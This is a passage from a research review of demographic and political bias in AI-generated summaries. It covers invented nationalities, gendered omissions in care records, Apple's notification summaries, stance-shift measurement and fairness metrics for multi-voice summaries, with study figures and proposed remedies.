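Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues found a stronger bias the same year in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023). They collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, each of which states the person's nationality. They then replaced the person's name with that of someone from another country and left the rest of the text unchanged.

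One paragraph described Antoine Richard, a French sprinter who had won several national titles. When the researchers replaced his name with Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother," although the paragraph mentioned neither Japan nor his parents.

The researchers counted a summary as hallucinated if it gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. They tested BART and Pegasus, both trained on XSum. They also tried training BART in two ways that change fewer of its parameters, either by adding small trainable modules called adapters or by retraining only its last layer.

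| Model | American names | European names | Asian names | African names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, standard training | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% |
| BART, adapters | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% |
| BART, last layer only | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% |
| Pegasus, standard training | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

Adapters cut BART's overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, and retraining only the last layer cut it to 4.6%. But Asian names still caused the most errors and European names the second most.

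The bias probably came from pretraining, before the models learned to summarize. To measure it at that stage, the researchers gave the pretrained models sentences such as "[Name] is a citizen of ___" and checked which country they gave the highest probability. BART chose the right country for 71% of Asian names, 55% of European ones, 35% of African ones and 14% of American ones. The more strongly a model associated a country with names from that country, the more often it tended to invent that nationality in summaries. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was about 0.8 for both BART and Pegasus.

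The different training methods made BART less likely to add an unsupported nationality. They did not remove the link between the name and the country, so the model still made this error most often with the same names. Training BART on other news collections also made errors rarer, but the correlation with the pretrained associations rose above 0.9. Pegasus also made fewer errors, mostly because it copied more of the source.

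Memorized facts about famous people don't seem to explain the pattern. When the researchers used names that did not come from Wikipedia, BART still invented a nationality for 32% of Vietnamese names and 26% of Chinese ones, compared with 4% of German and 2% of French ones. Ladhak and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The training text may describe Asian people in more stereotyped ways, or their names may be easier to tie to one country. Most Vietnamese names point to Vietnam, while speakers of Swahili live in several countries.

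Both models are now outdated, and a current model would probably copy "French" correctly from a short paragraph. The study remains relevant because most errors can still affect the same people even when the overall error rate falls.

### Care records of older people

Much of the bias in the examples so far was added content. Summaries can also be biased in what they leave out, and the best evidence of this comes from social care. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics (LSE) used real records from a London local authority, written between 2010 and 2020, in which social workers described older people's needs.

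Rickman had Llama 3 correct the spelling and punctuation in the records and then make a copy of each with the gender changed. He kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, apart from gendered words. This left the records of 617 people, 361 of them women, with an average age of 82.5.

Four models (BART and T5 from 2019, and Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B from 2024) summarized both versions of each of the 617 records at six maximum lengths. That makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), incorrectly gives the number as 29,616 pairs.

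Gemma described men's needs in stronger terms. This table shows how often certain words appeared in its 3,702 summaries for each gender.

| Word or group of words | Summaries of women | Summaries of men |
|---|---|---|
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Require" | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |

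"Complex" usually described a medical history. The summaries often used "despite" to say that a woman was coping well with her illnesses. The model also tended to describe a woman's record instead of the woman, with openings such as "The text describes Mrs. Smith's care needs." The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in the summaries of women and 2,726 times in those of men.

Some pairs show how much this can matter. In each row below, the two summaries describe the same record.

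| Version about a man | Version about a woman |
|---|---|
| He has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility." | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." |
| After a fall, he received hospital treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. | After a fall, she went to the hospital and had "subsequent health complications." |
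| He is "unable to receive chemotherapy." | For her, chemotherapy is "not recommended." |

These are some of the clearest examples, and chance may explain part of the difference in any one pair. The average differences were smaller. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women, but across so many summaries these differences are too large to be chance. Rickman found the same tendency in about 400 artificial case notes.

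Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women in any of the tests. It had also prepared the texts, which might have helped it slightly, but the result shows that a model of Gemma's size and age need not have Gemma's bias. BART and T5 showed less bias than Gemma but more than Llama 3. One BART summary of a woman's record ended by saying she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs," a sentence missing from the summary of the man's version.

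Gemma's bias came mainly from omission. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model added a diagnosis that was not in the record. A check for unsupported statements would therefore miss most of the bias, since "health complications" is a faithful description of delirium and a chest infection.

Scoring tools are another possible source of error in such tests. Rickman also used three of them to measure whether summaries sounded positive or negative, but dropped one because it gave different scores to the original records and their gender-swapped copies. The other two hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.09. Both rated Gemma's summaries of women as slightly more positive, which fits the word counts, but the word counts are much easier to interpret.

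The study did not test whether social workers who read the milder summaries would offer women less help, and an in-person assessment might correct a first impression. The source texts were also short, at most 500 words each, while a full care record can cover decades.

It is also unclear how many people the finding affects. According to LSE, more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is not known which models they use. Rickman tested a small, early version of Gemma, and Google has since released at least two further generations, which may behave differently. The evidence is mixed even for the older models, since Rickman cites another study in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias than other models when summarizing Wikipedia content.

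### Apple's on-device model

Apple summarizes notifications, messages and emails with a model that runs on the device and has about three billion parameters, fewer than either of Rickman's newer models. In February 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics published tests of the model for several kinds of bias.

For ethnicity, the team used counterfactual substitution. The Decoder reports that the researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories, each in four versions that gave the main character a different ethnicity. The model summarized each version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. It mentioned the character's ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the character was White, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

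The objection to this is that it treats being White as normal and anything else as worth reporting. A summary can mention a Hispanic man's ethnicity or omit a White man's without being wrong. But if news alerts about crime, for instance, usually named the ethnicity of Hispanic suspects and often omitted that of White ones, readers would get a false picture of who commits crime.

In the test with two workers and an ambiguous pronoun, the model chose one of them in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices matched gender stereotypes. As shares of the more than 70,000 texts, the results are:

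| Result | Calculation | Share of all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved according to the stereotype | 0.77 × 0.67 | About 52% |
| Resolved against the stereotype | 0.77 × 0.33 | About 25% |
| Left open | 1 − 0.77 | 23% |

A model that ignored gender and picked a person at random would match the stereotype about half the time. Apple's model followed the stereotype about twice as often as it went against it. Its choices closely tracked the share of women in each occupation in the US, so it seems to have learned a real statistical pattern. That pattern doesn't justify the guesses, because a statistic about nurses in general can't show which person a particular message is about. The 25% of cases that went against the stereotype were unsupported too.

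Another 900 texts covered characteristics such as age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. Each text left unclear which of two people a detail applied to. In one, a counselor had two clients, one of whom was gay, and one of the two had tested positive. The summary said the gay client had tested positive. Apple's model made up such a connection in 15% of the texts, and 72% of these connections matched a prejudice (about 11% of all texts). Google's Gemma3-1B, which is a third of the size, made one up in 6% of the texts, and 59% of these matched a prejudice (about 3.5% of all texts). The small size of Apple's model therefore doesn't explain the problem.

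The researchers also ran the model on 200 real BBC headlines. It kept women's first names in 80% of summaries and men's in 69%, so it more often referred to men by last name alone, which people associate with higher status. Part of this gap may come from the headlines themselves if the men in them were more famous or held different jobs. Steen and Markert found the same difficulty with ordinary news.

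### Do ambiguous test sentences reflect ordinary use?

According to AppleInsider, AI Forensics acknowledges that it designed its texts to expose bias and that real messages may not contain such ambiguous pronouns. The site considers this the biggest flaw in the research. The team also sent its texts to the model through the tools Apple offers app developers, so the results may differ somewhat from what Apple's own notification feature would produce.

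The objection is right that such unclear pronouns are rare. In most real messages, a name, an earlier sentence or the reader's own knowledge settles who "she" is. If one message in 1,000 contained a pronoun as unclear as those in the test, then at the 52% rate about one summary in 1,900 would contain a stereotyped guess. The 52% rate applies only to messages with unclear pronouns, so it doesn't measure how often iPhone summaries in general are sexist.

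But ambiguous texts help reveal what a model assumes. If every sentence made the answer clear, a biased model and an unbiased one could give the same summaries. Even a rare error would affect many people, because Apple's feature runs on hundreds of millions of devices. Readers may have no reason to check, since the summary doesn't show that the original was unclear.

Bias also appears in summaries of texts that aren't ambiguous. The biographies used by Ladhak and colleagues stated each person's nationality, and the records used by Rickman came from ordinary casework. The bias found with purpose-built texts is therefore a real tendency, but measuring how often it affects people would require a large sample of private messages.

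When Apple introduced its models in 2024, it said it works continuously to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases. The tests suggest that this work had not succeeded by early 2026.

### Summaries of life stories

Social scientists have started to use language models to find themes in long interviews, where a distorted summary could affect a study's conclusions. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, examined this risk using 154 interviews in which Black and White Americans described the main chapters of their lives. Because the interviews were confidential, the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all from 2024.

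Nobody can swap the race or gender of a person telling their life story and keep the story realistic. The researchers instead compared each summary with the interviewee's own words and checked whether the changes differed between groups. Some of the differences were:

- Llama 3.2 stayed closer in meaning to the words of White men than to those of Black men and women, and Llama 3.1 stayed closer to White men's words than to White women's. Qwen strayed furthest from the words of Black men.
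- Compared with the interviews, all three models increased the language of warmth for Black men. The language of competence increased most for White men.

The groups told different stories, so these comparisons can't separate bias from content as cleanly as a swap can. In a second test, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt that gave the person's race and gender. The interviews stayed the same, so the resulting shifts in the values identified came from the models. All three models identified self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men. Llama 3.1 identified hard work more often for White men and less often for White women.

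Three psychology students who knew the material also rated summaries of eight of the interviews. They found racial stereotypes in 8% to 21% of the ratings for Black interviewees, depending on the model, and in none of those for White interviewees. They noted gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men (25% to 33%) than of women (8% to 12%), which the researchers had not expected. These percentages are rough because there were only eight interviews and the raters agreed only moderately. The students generally rated the summaries of White people and women as warmer, whereas the software had found the increase in warmth among Black men.

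Individual mistakes are more troubling than the averages. One Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of White people, which became "hatred for white people" in a summary. In another summary, a man's whole life revolved around addiction, although he had begun his story with success at school. A third left out a woman's detailed account of sexual abuse in childhood.

Subbiah and colleagues point out that many of the measured shifts were small and that some models may still be good enough for certain uses. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, produced the fewest stereotypes, and they suggest from this that larger models may be more biased, but three small models and eight interviews are too little evidence to support that conclusion.

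### Remedies for demographic bias

One way to reduce this bias is to train a summarizer so that small changes in the source, such as a different name, affect the output less. *AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NewSum summarization workshop, describes such a method.

Their models first convert the source into a set of numbers, *e*, from which a second part of the network writes the summary. During training, the method finds the small change to those numbers that would most increase the training penalty *L*, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the human-written summary. The altered numbers are

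*e′* = *e* + *ε* · sign(∂*L*/∂*e*)

The derivative shows whether increasing each number would raise or lower the penalty, and *ε* sets the size of the change. The model then has to learn to write the same human summary from *e′*. The method doesn't refer to nationality or any other attribute, so in principle it could work against several kinds of bias.

The researchers tested it on Ladhak and colleagues' biographies. For comparison, they also trained BART on extra articles that software had translated into German and back, a common way to create paraphrases. The table shows how often each model invented a nationality. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100.

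| Model | Asian names | European names | All names | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, standard training | 13.4% | 7.6% | 5.6% | 43.5 |
| BART, with back-translated articles | 8.7% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 41.9 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 4.4% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 40.0 |
| Flan-T5, standard training | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 40.0 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 37.9 |

The AdvSumm training method removed about two-thirds of the nationalities that BART invented, but most of the remaining errors still involved people with Asian names. It hardly changed Flan-T5, which made few such errors to begin with. Flan-T5 without AdvSumm also did better than BART with it, so the choice of model mattered more than the training method.

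Gupta and colleagues write that the method doesn't compromise the quality of summaries, but BART's ROUGE-1 score fell by 3.4 points. Some of that loss may be harmless, since repeating the unsupported additions in XSum's human summaries also raises ROUGE scores. A larger *ε* reduces bias further but damages the summaries. The method also requires a model with separate parts for reading the source and writing the summary. Most current large language models are not built that way, and the researchers leave adapting the method to them for future work.

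Another remedy, recommended by Steen and Markert, is to make summaries more faithful in general, because most of the gender bias they found was in hallucinations. This should also reduce invented nationalities and pronouns assigned to the wrong person. It would help much less with Gemma's summaries of care records, where the statements were mostly supported and the bias was in what the model left out.

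The most practical way to deal with omissions at present is to test models before choosing one. Rickman's comparison would have led a council to prefer Llama 3 to Gemma, without retraining either model. He published his code and artificial case notes, and recommends that regulators require such tests for models used in long-term care, covering ethnicity and other protected characteristics as well as gender. A council would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and to include records like its own, because a model that treats men and women equally in short care notes may not do so in other kinds of records.

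## Shifts in political stance

Political slant is harder to test for than gender bias because people disagree about what a fair summary of a partisan article looks like. For example, an opinion piece in a local newspaper might read: "The council's reckless plan to close Elm Street library would rob children of the one warm, quiet place they have. It would save £90,000 a year. Councilors who vote for it should be ashamed." A summary could count as biased whether it repeats the writer's attack or states only the plan and the saving.

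### Keeping the stance or removing it

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Constitutes a Faithful Summary?* that a summary should keep the author's political stance, because dropping or changing it misrepresents the author and may misinform the reader. If every summary were neutral, readers would also see fewer opinions, which could weaken public debate. Slanted wording can also be useful information. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* that a journalist's tone and emphasis show how important they think an event is and, some argue, make their bias easier to see.

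The case for neutrality is that framing can give people very different impressions of the same facts and deepen political divisions. *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) proposed neutral summaries of left, center and right coverage as a remedy. AllSides, a US website that shows such coverage side by side, already publishes neutral summaries by experts, but writing them takes a lot of work.

The two standards lead to different measures of error. Let *s* be the stance of a text, with −1 for left, 0 for center and 1 for right. For a source *X* and a summary *Y*,

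preservation error = |*s*(*Y*) − *s*(*X*)|

neutrality error = |*s*(*Y*)|

If a left-leaning article gets a center summary, the preservation error is 1 and the neutrality error is 0. If it gets a left-leaning summary, the preservation error is 0 and the neutrality error is 1. The two standards agree only when the article is in the center.

| Summary of the library article | Keeps the stance? | Neutral? |
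|---|---|---|
| The council's reckless plan to close Elm Street library would rob children of a warm, quiet place. | Yes | No |
| The council may close Elm Street library, which would save £90,000 a year. | No | Yes |
| The writer condemns a plan to close Elm Street library, saying children would lose a warm, quiet place. It would save £90,000 a year. | Yes | Yes, because it attributes the opinion |

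Attribution is probably the best answer for an opinion piece. It is harder to apply to a news report whose slant comes from its choice of facts, because there may be no stated opinion to attribute.

The two camps also work on partly different tasks. Liu and colleagues summarize one article at a time, while Lee and colleagues combine several articles, so there is no single stance to preserve. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a system for two-sided topics that writes one summary of the views in favor, another of the views against, and a third that merges them.

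### Early experiments

Lee and colleagues collected 3,564 sets of articles from AllSides. Each set had a left, a center and a right article on the same event, plus the website's neutral summary. The headlines show how word choice can slant the account of an event. After a shooting in Portland, the left outlet wrote about a "suspect in killing of right-wing protester", while the right outlet wrote about an "Antifa-supporting gunman" and his "victim".

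To score a machine summary, the researchers picked out its strongly positive or negative words that did not appear in the neutral summary. They then added up a dictionary's ratings of how emotionally intense those words were. In a check with 50 pairs of summaries, this score matched people's choice of the more biased summary 80% of the time.

The source articles scored 10.40, and summaries by a version of BART trained on single news articles scored 3.32. Part of that drop may come from length, since a shorter text has fewer words to add up. But summaries by two models trained to combine several articles scored 7.51 and 8.61, and an automatic check found much more unsupported content in them. In one case, the source reported that Donald Trump had attacked a "phony" BuzzFeed story. The model introduced a political slant by hallucinating a tweet in which Trump accused the media of making it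 look as if the president had something to hide.

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, applied counterfactual substitution to politicians. They took 157,648 articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each man's name with the other's, or with that of Barack Obama or George W. Bush, and compared the summaries that four models produced.

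The three abstractive models mentioned Trump by name less often than the other presidents in the same story. They also used the word "administration" less often with his name, which can make a government's actions look like one man's. Most of the models tended to call Biden "Vice President", even in summaries of articles from 2021, when he was president. This was probably because the abstractive models were trained to summarize on news from 2007 to 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that time.

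Zhou and Tan do not describe these results as anti-Trump, and they leave open what an ideal pair of summaries would look like. Politicians have different histories and roles, so some differences may be reasonable. A swap can reveal that a model treats two politicians differently without showing whether the difference is justified.

Liu and colleagues tested six systems of the time, including GPT-3.5, on 500 news articles. A classifier labeled each article and summary as left, center or right. A summary's label differed from its article's in more than half of cases, and around a quarter of the summaries moved to the partisan extremes.

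Some of these shifts may be the classifier's mistakes. It labeled an article about the 2020 election as center but a summary of that article as right-leaning. The summary read "Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change", which few readers would call right-wing.

In *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) had several language models summarize 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ issues. The summaries consistently leaned toward the Democrats, most strongly on guns and healthcare.

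### Movement toward the center

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models. Each model first rated 12,000 news articles, which AllSides had labeled left, center or right in equal numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the labels most often, at 48%, compared with 33% for guessing. The five largest models all used the center label too often.

The models then summarized another 1,000 articles in about 100 tokens each, using one prompt for a faithful summary and three others for centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning summaries. Gemini 3 Pro labeled the stance of each summary. The table shows how often its label matched the requested stance.

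| Model | Centrist prompt | Left prompt | Right prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 92.4% | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.6% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.2% | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.2% | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 93.5% | 72.4% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.3% | 24.9% | 7.0% |
| Phi 4 mini | 90.8% | 17.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 89.4% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

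When a summary missed its target stance, Gemini usually labeled it center and rarely the opposite stance. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training pushes models toward the middle and that Grok's training is less strict, but they did not test this. The smallest models may have been worse at following the instructions.

These figures show how readily a model writes slanted text on request. The faithful prompt is closer to ordinary use. With that prompt, Gemini's labels for the five largest models' summaries matched the articles' AllSides labels only 41% to 44% of the time. Most of the mismatch probably came from the scoring, because Gemini matched AllSides only about 47% of the time even when it rated full articles in the first test. Gemini also overused the center label, which could make summaries look more centrist than they are.

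Xia and colleagues measured the shift in political stance introduced by the built-in assistants of three web browsers: Microsoft Edge, Google Chrome and Perplexity Comet. In February and March 2026, they collected the assistants' summaries of 13,777 US political news articles, then used GPT-5.2 to rate the ideology of each article and summary.

| Text | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
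| Original articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% |
| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% |

On average, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, and 95% of neutral articles received a neutral one. Some of this reduction could come from scoring errors, because a neutral article wrongly rated as slanted seems to lose its slant when its summary is rated correctly. Random errors would have little effect on the overall shares in the table, because they would affect articles and summaries alike. Those shares show a clear movement toward the center in Edge, a smaller one in Chrome and hardly any in Comet.

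Edge also reduced the share of right-leaning texts by nearly half, but the share of left-leaning ones by only a quarter. All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. On average, they toned down 41% of pro-Republican articles and 23% of anti-Republican ones, compared with 35% of pro-Democratic articles and 33% of anti-Democratic ones.

The researchers read 20 of the articles to find out why. Praise often came from selective quotation and emphasis, which a summary can easily even out, while criticism was more often the substance of the article. Articles critical of Republicans also tended to be entirely about that criticism, whereas criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme. These patterns explain part of the difference, but Edge may have a bias of its own. It introduced its summary as "neutral" instead of the usual "concise" for 6.6% of pro-Republican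 articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones.

Xia and colleagues call these changes a reduction in bias. By the preservation standard, the same changes are errors.

Summaries can also shift away from the center. *When Bigger Isn't Better* found that 13 open models underrepresented center views and overrepresented partisan ones when they combined articles from across the political spectrum. This doesn't contradict the browser results, because combining articles is a different task, but it means that summaries don't always shift toward the center. Xia and colleagues also found that 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries, and only 1% received left-leaning ones. Of the neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. The name of the outlet may have influenced the assistants, or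 the articles may have had a slant that the scorer missed.

### Comparing neutral summaries with left and right coverage

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, looked for slant without labeling the summaries. They chose 1,018 political events that left, center and right outlets had all covered. Four older models (Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini) summarized the center article on each event, with instructions to be neutral and objective. The researchers then measured whether each summary was more similar to the left or the right outlet's article.

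To do this, they used another model to convert each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and lower the more their directions differ.

Most summaries were about equally similar to both sides. Gemini's were slightly closer to the right than the other models', but its largest gap, with GPT-4o mini, was only 0.005, or about 0.14 standard deviations. That difference is statistically significant with so many events but probably too small for a reader to notice. The other three models did not differ significantly from each other.

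This test can compare models, but it can't show that any of them leans left or right overall, because the center article may itself be closer to one side's coverage. Even a perfect summary would then be closer to that side.

Two texts can also be similar but disagree. "The tax cut will create jobs" and "The tax cut will not create jobs" would probably get a high similarity score because they share a topic and nearly all their words. A summary could resemble a right-leaning article just because both quote the same senator.

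### What the stance labels measure

Most of the other studies rely on a model to judge stance, and that model can be politically biased itself. When Zhang and colleagues asked their four models to label news articles, the models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini was the most likely to mislabel both left- and right-leaning articles as center. A study that used Gemini to score stance might therefore find a shift toward the center that a study using another model would not.

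Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had one model write an argument for a given stance and another identify the stance from the text. They also compared the second model with human readers on a single proposition. The results suggest that drift arises both when a model writes the text and when a model reads it.

Human ratings help check a model's ratings, but people also disagree with each other. Xia and colleagues had two annotators rate the ideology of 25 articles and their 75 summaries on a five-point scale. The annotators gave the same rating 79% of the time. GPT-5.2 matched one of them 80% of the time, so on this small sample it agreed with that annotator about as often as the other annotator did. Most of the disagreements were by one point.

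The labels also follow American politics. Xia and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to treat support for public healthcare spending as left-leaning, although many European conservatives support it too. Even in the US, a single left-right scale can't capture every view. The browser study classifies *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, as right-leaning, but libertarians often side with the left on immigration and drugs.

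Some studies label every article with the political leaning of its outlet. *When Bigger Isn't Better* does this using AllSides ratings, and acknowledges that one outlet's articles can vary in ideology. A neutral report of an election result would be labelled right-leaning if it came from a right-leaning outlet, and a neutral summary of that report would then wrongly count as a shift in stance.

### Steering a summary toward the author's stance

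Liu and colleagues built a summarizer, P3Sum, that adjusts its stance as it writes. Most language models write one token at a time, so a classifier could judge only the part of the summary written so far. P3Sum is a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers for the whole summary and gradually turns them into text. This lets a classifier judge a complete draft at each of 1,000 steps:

1. The model uses the article and the current numbers to predict a draft of the whole summary.
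2. The classifier estimates how well the draft matches the article's stance.
3. The system adjusts the draft to improve the match.
4. It selects likely tokens, adds some random noise and begins the next step.

The adjustment is

*S′* = *S* + *λ* ∇*f*(*y* | *S*)

where *S* holds the draft's score for every possible token at each position, *y* is the article's stance, and *f* is the classifier's score for that stance. The gradient, ∇, shows which changes to *S* would raise the score fastest, and *λ* sets the size of the adjustment.

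The table shows how often the summaries kept the article's stance. POLITICS is a collection of political news.

| Articles | P3Sum | Best of the other systems |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 54.2% | 48.7% |
| XSum | 54.8% | 51.5% |
| POLITICS | 53.6% | 52.2% |

The same classifier steered and graded the summaries, which should favor P3Sum, yet almost half of its summaries still had a different label from the article. The many steps also make P3Sum slow, and its summaries overlapped less with the reference summaries than the best conventional system's did. Someone could also misuse the method by setting *y* to a stance the author doesn't hold.

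Asking a model to preserve the stance is simpler but unreliable. On XSum, such an instruction raised Llama 2's success rate from 43.0% to 51.5% but lowered that of Vicuna, another early chatbot model, from 45.4% to 36.0%. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) report more success with a related goal. Their method preserved more of an article's moral framing without reducing the summary's overall quality, according to automatic tests, crowd workers and experts.

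### Making summaries more neutral

Lee and colleagues trained BART on AllSides's neutral summaries, which lowered its score for emotionally loaded words from 3.32 to 2.85. But the trained model often copied slanted sentences from the sources, including one that called the investigation into Trump and Russia "a waste of time and taxpayer money".

A second version wrote a neutral headline first and then a summary to go with it. It reworded more and lowered the score to 2.53. However, its result on FEQA, the question-based check for unsupported content, fell from 58.5% to 46.0%, so it may have lost some accuracy in becoming more neutral. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) describes a similar training method with two more penalties meant to reduce slant.

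Other methods correct slant without retraining the model. *When Bigger Isn't Better* tested four fairness prompts. Step-by-step instructions gave the most consistent improvements, but none of the prompts did much to preserve the sources' attitudes toward the people and organizations they mentioned. The summaries also left out more of those names.

*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could correct slant that a user had requested. Five small models summarized transcripts of 100 videos of US congressional debates. Some prompts requested a liberal or conservative slant, and adversarial prompts also tried to get around the models' safety training.

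The researchers compared three remedies. The first was a reasoning prompt to list the arguments for and against the policy before writing. The second was preference training, which taught the model to favor the better summary in each pair. The third was self-correction, in which the model wrote a summary, checked it for loaded language and partisan framing, and rewrote it using the transcript and its own criticisms. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, scored the summaries from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased).

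| Request | Remedy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 4.2 |
| Slanted | None | 1.7 |
| Slanted | Reasoning prompt | 4.2 |
| Slanted | Preference training | 4.0 |
| Adversarial | None (first draft) | 2.5 |
| Adversarial | Self-correction | 4.5 |
| Adversarial | Reasoning prompt and self-correction | 4.6 |

The paper's text gives the average for slanted requests without a remedy as 2.14, but the scores it lists for the five models average 1.7. The improvement is large either way. However, no human checked the scores, and the self-correction prompt instructed the models to remove much the same faults that the judge was scoring.

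The experiment also dealt with slant that a user had requested. Models may be worse at detecting slant that nobody requested, such as Edge's tendency to tone down right-leaning articles. The judge lowered a summary's score for endorsing a partisan view, so a corrected summary could still report each speaker's argument, as the attributed version of the library article does.

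## Whose views are left out when many voices are summarized

A summary of 500 product reviews, parliamentary speeches or replies to a public consultation has to leave out most of the contributors, so the system selects whose views to include as well as which facts. If it selects badly, readers will get a false idea of what people think, even if every sentence is faithful to its source.

### Proportional and equal representation

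Researchers mainly use two rules to judge whether a summary represents groups fairly. Under proportional representation, each group's share of the summary matches its share of the source. Under equal representation, every group gets the same share. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) applied both rules to summaries of tweets and did not recommend one over the other.

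Suppose a council receives 100 comments on the plan to close Elm Street library, 60 against it and 40 in favor, and a summary covers them in ten sentences. The proportional rule asks for six sentences against and four in favor, and the equal rule asks for five each. To measure how far a summary falls short, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, use a formula that can be written as

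shortfall = (1/*r*) Σₖ max(0, *tₖ* − *sₖ*)

Here *r* is the number of groups, *tₖ* is the share that the rule gives group *k*, and *sₖ* is the share it gets in the summary. If the summary has eight sentences against and two in favor, the supporters get a share of 0.2. The proportional rule gives them 0.4, so the shortfall is (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.10. The equal rule gives them 0.5, so the shortfall is 0.15.

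Zhang and colleagues also use a pass mark. A summary is unfair if any group gets less than 80% of its target.

| Sentences against and in favor | Proportional shortfall | Passes? | Equal shortfall | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.10 | No | 0.15 | No |
| 7 and 3 | 0.05 | No | 0.10 | No |
| 6 and 4 | 0 | Yes | 0.05 | Yes |
| 5 and 5 | 0.05 | Yes | 0 | Yes |

The 7-to-3 and 5-to-5 summaries both miss the proportional target of 6 to 4 by one sentence, but only the 7-to-3 summary fails. It gives the smaller side a quarter less than its share, while the 5-to-5 summary gives the larger side only a sixth less.

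A proportional summary shows roughly how many people hold each view, while an equal one makes it easier to compare the arguments. Both work badly when one side is tiny. If 97 residents opposed the closure and three supported it, an equal summary would make the town look evenly divided. A proportional one would have room for less than a sentence on the three supporters and would probably leave them out.

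Counting sentences suits extractive summaries, in which each sentence has one author. In an abstractive summary, "Many residents value the children's room" might cover 25 comments at once. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) therefore proposed a measure called Equal Coverage, which starts from the individual comments. As *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* explains, software estimates the probability that each summary sentence covers a given comment, then takes the average:

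*p*(*dᵢ*, *S*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ *p*(*dᵢ*, *sⱼ*)

where *dᵢ* is a comment and *S* is a summary with *m* sentences, *s₁* to *sₘ*. The summary is fair if comments from every group are equally likely to be covered. Larger groups have more comments, so this standard is closer to proportional than to equal representation.

### From tweets to language models

The earliest work on fairness that Zhang and colleagues cite is a 2008 paper by Giuseppe Carenini and Jackie Cheung. It compared extractive and abstractive summaries of opinions and examined whether it mattered how controversial the opinions were. Research on fairness to groups of authors began in 2018 with the work of Dash's team.

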